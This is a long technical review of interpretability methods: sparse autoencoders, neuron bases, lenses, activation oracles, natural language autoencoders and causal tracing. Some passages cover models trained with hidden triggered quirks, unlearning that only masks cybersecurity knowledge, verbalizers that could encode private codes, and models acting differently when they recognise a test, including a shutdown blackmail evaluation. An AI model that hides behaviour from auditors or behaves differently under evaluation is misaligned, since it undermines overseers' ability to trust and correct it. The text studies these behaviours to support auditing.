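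The features an SAE learns also depend on the random start of its training, as Paulo and Belrose reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). However, Bricken and colleagues found the Arabic-script feature in two separately trained transformers. The results may be compatible. In the artificial test, SAEs recovered common features and missed rare ones. If that holds in language models, two dictionaries should both contain a feature as common and distinctive as Arabic script but differ in much of the rest. Unfortunately, the features an auditor cares about are likely to be among the rare ones.

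### When the question is already known

Sparse dictionaries have also disappointed on practical tasks. Supervised methods, which learn from labelled examples, often outperform them. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found this for probing in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its own negative results in March 2025 and later announced a change of strategy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

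The main reply is that labeling examples for a probe requires knowing what to look for. An auditor who suspects that a model flatters its users can collect flattering and candid answers and train a probe on them. Without a suspicion, the auditor has nothing to label but can still examine the features an SAE finds.

This is a good defence of SAEs as a source of ideas. A dictionary can suggest useful questions even if its entries are not the model's own units, because the auditor will test each suggestion by other means. The experiments with random networks lower the dictionary's value somewhat, since a feature may reflect a pattern in the text that the model never learned to use. Neurons are an alternative source of ideas that also needs no labels, and using them doesn't require training a second network.

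### Neurons as a sparse basis

Researchers had turned away from neurons partly because computations seemed to spread over too many of them. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons were wrong to use the MLP's output. That output is the sum of all the neurons' contributions, and its coordinates are no more meaningful than those of the residual stream. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations instead.

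Their main test was grammatical agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". Let $D$ be the difference between the two logits. The researchers ranked neurons by their estimated influence on $D$, kept the top ones as they were, and set all the others to their average values. The score, called faithfulness, is

$$\frac{D_{\text{kept}} - D_{\text{none}}}{D_{\text{full}} - D_{\text{none}}},$$

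where $D_{\text{none}}$ is the difference with every unit set to its average. If the full model prefers "are" by 4 logits, the averaged model has no preference and the selected neurons alone give 3.8, faithfulness is 0.95. A companion score does the reverse, averaging only the selected neurons to see whether the preference disappears.

Neuron activations needed about a hundredth as many units as MLP outputs, but somewhat more than SAE features. A better way of estimating influence closed the remaining gap. With it, about 200 of the model's roughly 460,000 neurons gave nearly perfect scores in both directions.

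The same method worked on questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" It picked out 257 neurons, from which the researchers chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states. Adjusting a single neuron changed the answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions. Suppressing the group for the general idea of a state did not change the top answer in the Dallas example.

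These experiments concern how many neurons a task involves, not whether each neuron has one meaning. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that 257 neurons are too many for a person to interpret easily. They also chose the 23 partly because their descriptions fitted the story.

### Was superposition a misreading?

Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes a working hypothesis about meaning in an October 2026 essay. Much of the evidence for superposition came from InceptionV1, an image model in which Cammarata and Chris Olah had found a car feature that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought the model was storing the car feature in those neurons and that later neurons recovered it from the combination, but Cammarata now reports that no later neuron does this.

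Retraining gave a stronger result. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were in a model of the same size trained on the same data with newer architectural improvements. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small networks covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each. If a shortage of neurons causes unrelated concepts to share one, the small networks should instead have had the most confusing neurons.

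The evidence for language models is more preliminary. Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, have one main job when strongly positive and strongly negative activations are counted separately, and that roughly another 7 percent have two related jobs. Many apparent mixtures have a history that explains them. For example, one neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and ended up firing on "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be before it is ignored. Observers will also find a common theme more often if they can look for it afterwards than if they have to name it in advance.

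*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study that Cammarata co-authored, tested how well written descriptions predict the behaviour of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents wrote the descriptions, and a judge used them to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage. The judge was right 95 percent of the time when the alternatives were random text, but the partly random dictionaries of Korznikov and colleagues reached 88 percent on a similar test, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description, which repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage. They still found some neurons that mix unrelated meanings.

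Older image models remain a problem for the broader claim. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that, in AlexNet, neurons were less faithful to the network and harder to understand than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. This result is consistent with Cammarata's account if AlexNet's architecture gives it messy layers, as InceptionV1's does. If so, whether neurons are good units would depend on the network.

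### What neurons are good for

In November 2026, two posts from Anthropic's fellowship programme examined neurons in open-weight models by what they add to the output as well as by what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the same push towards "John" to the residual stream, although it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs mostly kept their meaning.

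Facts are spread across many neurons, but in a way that can still be interpreted. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press account of both posts, reports that the researchers tested 18 facts and had to remove between 44 and 273 neurons to erase each of 15 of them. When they intervened on neurons involved in recalling that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges instead. A defender of SAEs could fairly answer that if a fact needs a hundred neurons, the useful unit is the group, and researchers still need a method for finding groups.

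*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests neurons on steering and on detecting harmful text. For steering, the fixed vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream did about as well as vectors from trained methods. For detection, neurons generally beat keyword and similarity search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. One reason may be that a neuron's activity can be ambiguous. The John neuron has a consistent output, but its activity alone is not enough to tell whether the text concerns hacking or the Bible. SAEs have been criticised for the same weakness against supervised methods, and that criticism applies to neurons too.

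The experiment most relevant to auditing used 68 small add-ons that modify a model's behaviour, 58 with a hidden quirk and 10 without. Claude Opus 5.5, the auditor, received no description of the training and examined each of the 58 three times with each set of tools. According to 新智元, it identified the quirk in 40 percent of audits when it could see only outputs. Steering along the directions that fine-tuning had changed most raised this to 61 percent, and readings from neurons raised it to 75 percent. One model would discuss Israeli food only if the year was 2027. No audit prompt mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it all three times.

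This is good evidence that neurons contain information about hidden behaviour that the outputs did not reveal, but it does not show whether neurons are better than SAEs. The method compares each neuron with the same neuron before fine-tuning, so an auditor needs the earlier model, and a flaw already present in that model would not stand out.

The posts also describe tests of unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge, using 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. Some of the 23 unlearned models scored close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. But when the researchers removed the letters A to D and compared how probable each written answer was, 14 of the 23 still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. This comparison needed only output probabilities, but examining the models' neurons helped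 explain the result. In several models, resetting a few dozen neurons made suppressed answers rank first again.

For two unlearning methods, the researchers removed a single direction along which unlearning had shifted the activations. The share of questions for which the model ranked the correct answer first rose from 32–47 percent to 72–84 percent. That direction did not correspond to any single neuron, so even work that favours neurons sometimes needs another unit to explain an effect.

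### What would decide between them

The neuron and sparse-feature views are closer than the dispute suggests. Llama 3.1 8B has about 460,000 neurons, and each adds its own vector to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. With more than a hundred vectors per dimension, they cannot all be at right angles, so the neurons already form a large overlapping dictionary of the kind that an SAE tries to learn. Researchers still disagree about whether the SAE's dictionary describes the computation better than the neurons do. Neurons also cover only the MLPs, so the information that attention heads move between positions needs some other description.

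Researchers could test the superposition hypothesis by training language models of several sizes on the same text and comparing their individual neurons. If neurons in the smaller models combine unrelated concepts, that would support the hypothesis. If they are merely less specific, as in Cammarata's image models, that would weaken the case for untangling neurons.

A direct test would compare SAE features and neurons in the same experiment. Arora and colleagues want new dictionary methods compared with neurons, and Korznikov and colleagues want them to beat dictionaries with random parts. Researchers could take a model with a planted behaviour, allow each method the same number of units, and use only the units' labels to predict what deleting them will do on new prompts. The result would favour SAEs if a few features were enough to predict and remove the behaviour and the same number of neurons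 was not. If neurons did as well, the learned dictionary would add only reconstruction error and extra training.

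## Translating activations into words

Features and neurons need labels before anyone can read them, but other methods translate an activation directly into words. Some return a ranked list of tokens, some answer a question, and the most ambitious write several short English passages about the activation's contents. It is harder to tell how much of the output came from the activation when the output is richer.

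### Lenses

The logit lens applies the unembedding to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did not exist. As Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, writes it, the lens returns

$$\mathrm{top}_k\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h)\big),$$

where $h$ is the activation, norm is the rescaling that the model performs before the unembedding $W_U$, and $k$ is the number of tokens to list, often 30. For "The capital of France is", the list might include "Paris" several layers before the end. The method needs no training. It works best in late layers, where little remains to be added to the residual stream. In early layers a concept may lie along a different direction from the one the unembedding reads, and the list is mostly noise.

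The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for what the later layers do. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked how a small change to $h_t$, the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, shifts $y_{t'}$, the final-layer vector at the same or a later position $t'$. For small changes the relationship is linear, and a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it. They averaged this matrix over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

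$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{prompts},\ t \le t'} \frac{\partial y_{t'}}{\partial h_t}, \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_t)\big).$$

The result $p$ holds a score for every token in the vocabulary. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Averaging matters because the Jacobian for a single prompt mixes a general tendency to output a word with how that word is used in the particular prompt. Because $t'$ runs over later positions, the lens also picks up words the model might output only later.

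Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction tied to one token. There are more tokens than dimensions, so unrestricted sums of these directions could produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of points that can be produced by adding a few of the directions, usually no more than 25, with nonnegative weights. The nearest such point to an activation is its J-space component, which never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance.

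Their main experiment tests whether this small part affects the model's answers. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions each activation contained and swapped the two amounts, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, 5 units of spider and 1 of ant would become 1 and 5. The top answer changed to "6". Across 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended answer 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

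Swapping the animals took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answers. This suggests that the animal swap doesn't work just because the "spider" direction has some "8" mixed into it, since both swaps should then work at the same depth. The researchers also built directions for the middle step without the lens, by averaging activations, and split each one into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part held roughly 10 to 15 percent of the variance, and swapping it changed the answer on 61 percent of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer on 28 percent, which fell to 6 percent when they held the J-space part fixed.

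A concept's absence from the lens is much weaker evidence than its presence. When Sonnet continued a passage with lines of even width, it broke the lines in the right place, yet no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping number directions did not move the breaks. Numbers appeared only when a question required the model to report the line length or reason with it. The lens also covers only concepts that fit in one token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

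The J-lens may not work on every model either. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the older logit lens beat it at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The failure may be due more to GPT-2 than to the method, since those models are tiny by current standards and Neuronpedia, a site for exploring the inside of open models, shows the spider example in a version of Qwen.

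### Activation oracles

A list of tokens can contain "user", "nurse" and "angry" without showing whether the user is a nurse or is angry with one. An activation oracle can express the difference. It is a copy of the language model, fine-tuned to take activations as part of its prompt and answer questions about them.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put a placeholder token in the prompt for each activation, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, they add each activation $v_i$ to the residual stream $h_i$ at its placeholder, scaled to the length of what is already there:

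$$h'_i = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}.$$

The oracle learns from about a million questions with known answers. Some are about a system prompt that the oracle cannot see, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest are about which tokens came just before or after the activations.

In a harder test, Karvonen and colleagues used the oracles to find information that no prompt contained. Other researchers had trained copies of a model to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracles had been trained only on activations from the original model, not from these copies. They identified the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

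Oracles guess when they lack the information to answer, because they aren't trained to express uncertainty. Their answers can also come from the question itself. For example, an oracle asked whether a model represents its user as Russian may say yes because that is a plausible reply. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple rewordings changed accuracy by up to 10 percent. Using an oracle also requires the auditor to know what to ask.

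### Natural language autoencoders

The natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, describes an activation in words without being asked a question about it. Nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can mark a description right or wrong. Anthropic explains that one can instead check whether the description contains enough information to rebuild the activation.

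An NLA has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token's embedding, along with a fixed instruction to describe it, and writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor, a copy cut off after layer $\ell$, reads only that text and turns it back into a vector. With $h$ for the activation, $z$ for a description sampled from the verbalizer $V$, and $R$ for the reconstructor, the loss is

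$$L = \mathbb{E}_h\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)}\, \lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2.$$

The researchers first scale every activation to length 1, so the description does not have to convey how long the vector was.

The reconstructor and the verbalizer need different kinds of training. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with a text as input and a vector as the target, and the gradient of the error gives the direction in which to adjust each weight. This gradient cannot pass back into the verbalizer through the sampled words, because a word cannot change by a tiny amount. The verbalizer's weights affect the loss only by changing how likely each description is.

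Reinforcement learning suits that situation. In the open-model versions, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of one activation, and each receives a reward of $-\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$. Training then makes the descriptions with higher rewards more likely. If three descriptions give errors of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the first becomes more likely and the third less likely.

Both parts need initial training before reinforcement learning, because an unmodified model produces nonsense when given a middle-layer activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They then trained both parts on these summaries paired with the real activations. After this initial training, the system typically explained 30 to 40 percent of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement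 learning raised the figure to between 60 and 80 percent.

A penalty keeps the verbalizer's wording close to the warm start. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, points out that the descriptions therefore get some of their inner-monologue tone from Opus 4.5's guesses. This tone is not evidence that the activation contained a thought.

### Hidden codes and an edited rhyme

The loss does not require the text to mean what it appears to mean, so the two parts could develop a private code. In some early runs without the warm start, the text did turn to gibberish while reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for subtler codes by altering finished descriptions before the reconstructor read them. Paraphrasing, translating into French and shuffling the passages reduced the variance explained only slightly, and this reduction did not grow over training. Compressing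 a description to two or three sentences reduced it much more, but compression also removes information. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) audited a released NLA and likewise found that the score depends on the gist of the text, not its wording.

To test whether a verbalizer and its reconstructor had developed private conventions, Denamganaï paired the verbalizer with a reconstructor from another family of NLAs. For Qwen2.5-7B, the substitute reconstructor did no worse than the original. For Gemma-3-12B, the original did somewhat better, so that pair had developed some private conventions.

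Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether a description has anything to do with what the model goes on to write. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and read the activation at the line break. The description mentioned a rabbit, the rhyme the model was about to use. The researchers changed the rabbit words to mouse words, with "carrots" becoming "cheese" and "habit" becoming "house", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation at that one token:

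$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}, \qquad \Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z_{\text{original}}).$$

Once $\alpha$ was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. About half the attempts succeeded. Others produced rambling lines such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6.

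The edit contained the word "mouse", so the vector may simply have made the model more likely to mention mice. A second edit avoids this problem. Under a system prompt that rewarded even numbers, Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number when the user asked for an odd one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description gave a vector that produced odd answers more often than a random vector did. But the set-up was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the model's original behaviour through the public version of Opus 4.6.

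Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, offer a weaker interpretation of this result. The vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may be responding as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers lose points. In that case, the experiment shows that the reconstructor can produce meaningful directions, but not whether the verbalizer had correctly described a belief about rewards.

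### What the descriptions get wrong

NLA descriptions contain many false statements, which researchers call confabulations. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records included the false claim that the text mentioned a particular chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model split descriptions into claims and compare them with the text. Claims about themes were supported by the text more often than claims about details. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, the text supported 64 percent of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes, 28 percent of those about named entities and 24 percent of those about details.

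When the researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of a text, claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true than claims that appeared once. On average, deleting a true claim from a description hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were true.

Open-model NLAs do worse. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked the four that Anthropic released and found that the source text contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93 percent of the claims in their descriptions. Some unsupported claims could still be true of the model's internal state, but comparing them with the text cannot show this. A judge that saw the descriptions but not the text still picked the text's true continuation from ten options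 at least 96 percent of the time.

An example from Lek and colleagues shows how a description can be wrong but still informative. The text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description contained "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". Every name is wrong, but the reader still learns that the text is giving somebody's real name and roughly how it ends. A reconstructor can use that information too, so training does little to discourage such errors. In three open models that Lek and colleagues trained, confabulation rose as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found it roughly constant.

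The warm start affects an NLA's explanations in ways the reconstruction score doesn't measure. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B that began from deliberately false summaries. After training, it explained 68 percent of the variance, compared with 70 percent for a normal NLA, but 99.3 percent of its claims were implausible. One likely reason for the similar score is that even the false summaries quoted the last token correctly, and the passage about the last token contributes most to the reconstruction. Training did remove useless material. When every summary ended with a call for the destruction of Carthage, that sentence disappeared within 100 iterations.

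Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can show whether an NLA's explanations are true. Suppose an NLA always wrote "honest" for "deceptive" and the reverse, and its reconstructor had learned to swap them back. The reconstruction error would be unchanged, but a human reader would draw the opposite conclusion. Paraphrasing the explanation would not expose the swap either, since a faithful paraphrase keeps the false claim. The warm start, not the loss, makes such a complete reversal unlikely.

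An auditor usually needs to choose between similar accounts of what happened, so Denamganaï tested whether NLA descriptions help with this. For each of about 95 conversations per model, a judge read an NLA description and ranked a true account against rivals with one or two details changed. On a scale where 0 is the score with shuffled descriptions and 100 is a perfect ranking, the judge scored 12 for Qwen and about 25 for Gemma. When given the transcript instead, it scored 92 to 100. The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from.

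Two groups have changed the training. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave the verbalizer activations from many layers and added a reward for checkably true claims. This made claims substantially more accurate, but it worked only as a short final phase of training, because longer use made the text vague. Lek and colleagues changed what the reconstructor predicts, so that descriptions were rewarded for narrowing the range of possible activations rather than for improving a single best guess. A description that narrows an activation to two opposite directions is informative, but it does not improve a single best guess, because the two directions average to zero. The new reward limited the growth of confabulation but did not eliminate it.

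### The describing model's own knowledge

A description of an activation can be true even when some of its information did not come from the activation. If an activation contains little more than the name Marie Curie, a verbalizer can add "physicist" from its own memory, whether or not the model under study had represented her profession. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns of a related shortcut, in which an oracle recovers the surrounding text from the activation and then bases its answer on that text.

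*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this objection on two predecessors of today's oracles. On standard questions, such as naming a given country's currency, the same language model did as well from the text alone as the trained reader did from activations, with both averaging 64 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. Success on such questions is therefore not evidence that a method reads anything beyond the input.

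The researchers then trained the target model, but not the verbalizer, on facts about invented people with invented attributes. The verbalizer scored zero on all six attributes. They also trained the verbalizer and not the target, so that the target's activations could not contain the facts. The verbalizer still gave the "right" answer 12 to 50 percent of the time, depending on the method and attribute, because it was drawing on its own training.

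Later oracles do somewhat better. Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt a version of the test, assigning real foods and sports at random to invented people. Their oracles, which had never seen these facts, scored about 14 percent on open models and 35 percent on Claude Haiku 3.5, compared with about 5 percent for untrained open models. These scores indicate that at least some of what an oracle reports comes from the activation. The secret-word result also supports this, since the word was only in the altered model's weights.

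The best evidence against pure guessing by NLAs comes from Bazzani and Mossing, who asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. With almost all of 32 phrasings, Qwen did better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text. The descriptions therefore contained information that Qwen could not readily report from the text. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the text contained clues that a stronger model could use. NLA training may have made the verbalizer better than Qwen at using such clues.

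Information about the model's own processing is harder to get. Denamganaï gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to see whether the hint changed their answers. A linear probe could detect from the activations whether it had, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Bazzani and Mossing report that NLAs gave predictors no advantage over the transcript when they had to say how a change to the prompt would alter a model's behaviour.

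The objection also applies to audits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied an NLA to a model with a planted objective, but they made the verbalizer from the same model, so the verbalizer's weights already contained the planted knowledge.

### Measuring unspoken evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use, possibly without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for this evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6. An NLA writes up to about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading its descriptions for all of a long transcript is impractical. The researchers instead chose 50 random tokens from each response and counted the transcript as showing evaluation awareness if a grader found a reference to being tested in any of the descriptions. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97 percent of 186 descriptions.

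Nobody can observe what the model really represents about its situation, so the researchers changed things that ought to affect it. They made three comparisons:

- **Tests and real use.** Of 50 transcripts from the company's own use of its coding tool, the method flagged 2, both conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never stated any suspicion. Dubach gives the rate for SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, as 26 percent, compared with under 1 percent of ordinary chat traffic.
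- **Steering.** The researchers took the difference between activations on a prompt that said the model was being tested and on a matched prompt that did not. Adding this direction raised the NLA measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
- **Realism.** Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone in a laboratory. The measure fell or stayed level on all 11, though several differences were within the noise.

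The steering result is the least surprising of the three. It is a useful check that the NLA detects a testing direction when someone adds one, but it does not show that the direction was active beforehand. The comparison with real use is more informative, although 2 in 50 is a rough estimate of the background rate, and 5 percent is barely above it.

Together the comparisons support a claim about direction: when a model has more reason to suspect a test, the measure tends to rise. They do not make it a measure of how strongly the model suspects one, or how often. The rule of counting any mention among 50 tokens is arbitrary and affects the result a great deal. Suppose each description had an independent 0.5 percent chance of mentioning a test. The share of transcripts flagged would be

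$$1 - 0.995^{50} \approx 22\%,$$

and with 100 tokens it would be 39 percent, with no change in the model at all.

The NLA measure can also miss awareness that the model states explicitly. One evaluation tests whether the model resorts to blackmail after learning that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. This was the only evaluation where Opus 4.6 stated in more than 5 percent of transcripts that it suspected a test, and the NLA measure was lower than the rate of stated suspicion. The measure uses only fifty tokens from a response of several thousand, so it will often miss the passage where the model states its suspicion. The small sample does not fully explain the gap, because descriptions of tokens right next to such passages did not mention a test either.

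Šekrst and Geld question what the measure tracks, even when it changes as expected. An activation that encoded artificial wording or benchmark formatting would also differ between tests and real use, and weaken when somebody rewrote the prompt. The verbalizer might translate it as "this is a safety evaluation" because such text usually is one. Conversations in which real users paste in exam questions could help distinguish recognition of a test from recognition of its format. If the NLA flagged those conversations as often as the benchmark, even where the context made clear that a real person needed the answer, the measure would be tracking the format.

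## Causal tracing and activation patching

Activation patching tests whether a model's answer depends on a particular activation. It replaces that activation in one run with its value from another run and measures how the output changes. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, the best-known early version, to find where GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) recalls facts.

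### One fact, three runs

Causal tracing runs a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". In the clean run, the researchers save every activation. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, "The Space Needle". The noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, which is enough to remove most of the information about the subject. The third run uses the same noise, but the researchers restore the clean activation at one layer and one token, and the later layers compute from it as usual.

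Let $P$ be the probability of "Seattle" in the clean run, $P_*$ its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,h}$ its probability when the clean activation $h$ is restored. Then

$$\text{total effect} = P - P_*, \qquad \text{indirect effect of } h = P_{*,h} - P_*.$$

Suppose the probability of the correct answer is 0.90 in the clean run, 0.10 in the run with noise, and 0.50 when one activation is restored. The total effect is 0.80 and the indirect effect is 0.40, so restoring that activation recovers half of the probability lost to the noise. The indirect effects of different activations don't add up to the total effect, because the same information passes through many of them. For example, restoring the final layer's vector at the last token always recovers the full effect.

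Meng and colleagues repeated this for every layer and token on 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL predicted correctly. Noise reduced the average probability of the correct answer from 27 percent to about 8.5 percent, an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Indirect effects were large at the end of the prompt in the last layers, just before the model produces its answer. Unexpectedly, they were also large at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where the average indirect effect peaked at 8.7 points at layer 15 of 48.

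The researchers then restored the outputs of MLPs and attention separately. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6. In another test, they restored an activation but held that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Activations from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of it. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle-layer MLPs take in the subject's identity and add facts about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

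Individual facts can depart from the average pattern. When the model located the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", not "Electric".

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

To test their account, Meng and colleagues changed facts by editing the weights of one MLP. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the MLP's second weight matrix $W$ as a memory that returns a value $v$ when given a key $k$, so that $Wk \approx v$. The key $k_*$ for the Space Needle is the pattern of neuron activations at the last token of its name, averaged over several contexts. An optimiser finds a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" instead. The new matrix is

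$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*},$$

where $C$ records how keys are distributed in ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, and $C$ steers the change away from keys that other text often uses.

After such edits, GPT-2 XL assigned a higher probability to the new answer than to the original on 96 percent of paraphrased prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it assigned the true answer the higher probability 75 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent before editing. Edits generalised best when made in the middle layers at the last subject token, as expected from the tracing results.

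That agreement was between averages. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether it held for individual facts, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. If tracing locates a fact, an edit should work better at layers where the tracing effect for that fact is large. At layer 6, the default for ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in edit success, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6 percent, and the two together explained 94.8 percent.

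Part of this result may be a ceiling effect. ROME's average success was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those tests, the layer explained only 58.5 percent of the variance on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing added the most when the editing task closely resembled tracing itself, with noise on the subject and the correct answer as the target.

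Hase and colleagues think causal tracing does show where a model carries information about a fact as it processes a prompt, but that this is a different question from where a change to the weights would best alter the answer. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit at one layer may override what several others contribute. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well. On average, tracing also helped identify the right token to edit. However, if edits succeed at layers where tracing shows little effect, this weakens the common argument that a fact was stored at a layer because an edit there succeeded.

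### How the set-up changes the answer

Other patching experiments differ from causal tracing in several ways, and the method of corruption strongly affects the results. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject's embeddings, which makes them unlike anything the model saw in training. Other experiments replace the subject with a similar one, such as "The Colosseum is in" for "The Eiffel Tower is in". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts. When they restored MLP outputs at the last subject token in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but replacing the subject produced a barely noticeable one. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers they restored together.

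They found a possible reason in a simpler task. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", a model should answer "Mary", the indirect object. In GPT-2 small, attention heads called name movers attend to a name earlier in the prompt and copy it to the output. On ordinary prompts, their average attention weight on "Mary" was 0.58. With noise on the second "John", they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Other heads, called S-inhibition heads, reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' clean values fully recovered the model's preference for the right name when the prompt had been corrupted by replacing a name, but recovered only about half of it when the prompt had been corrupted with noise.

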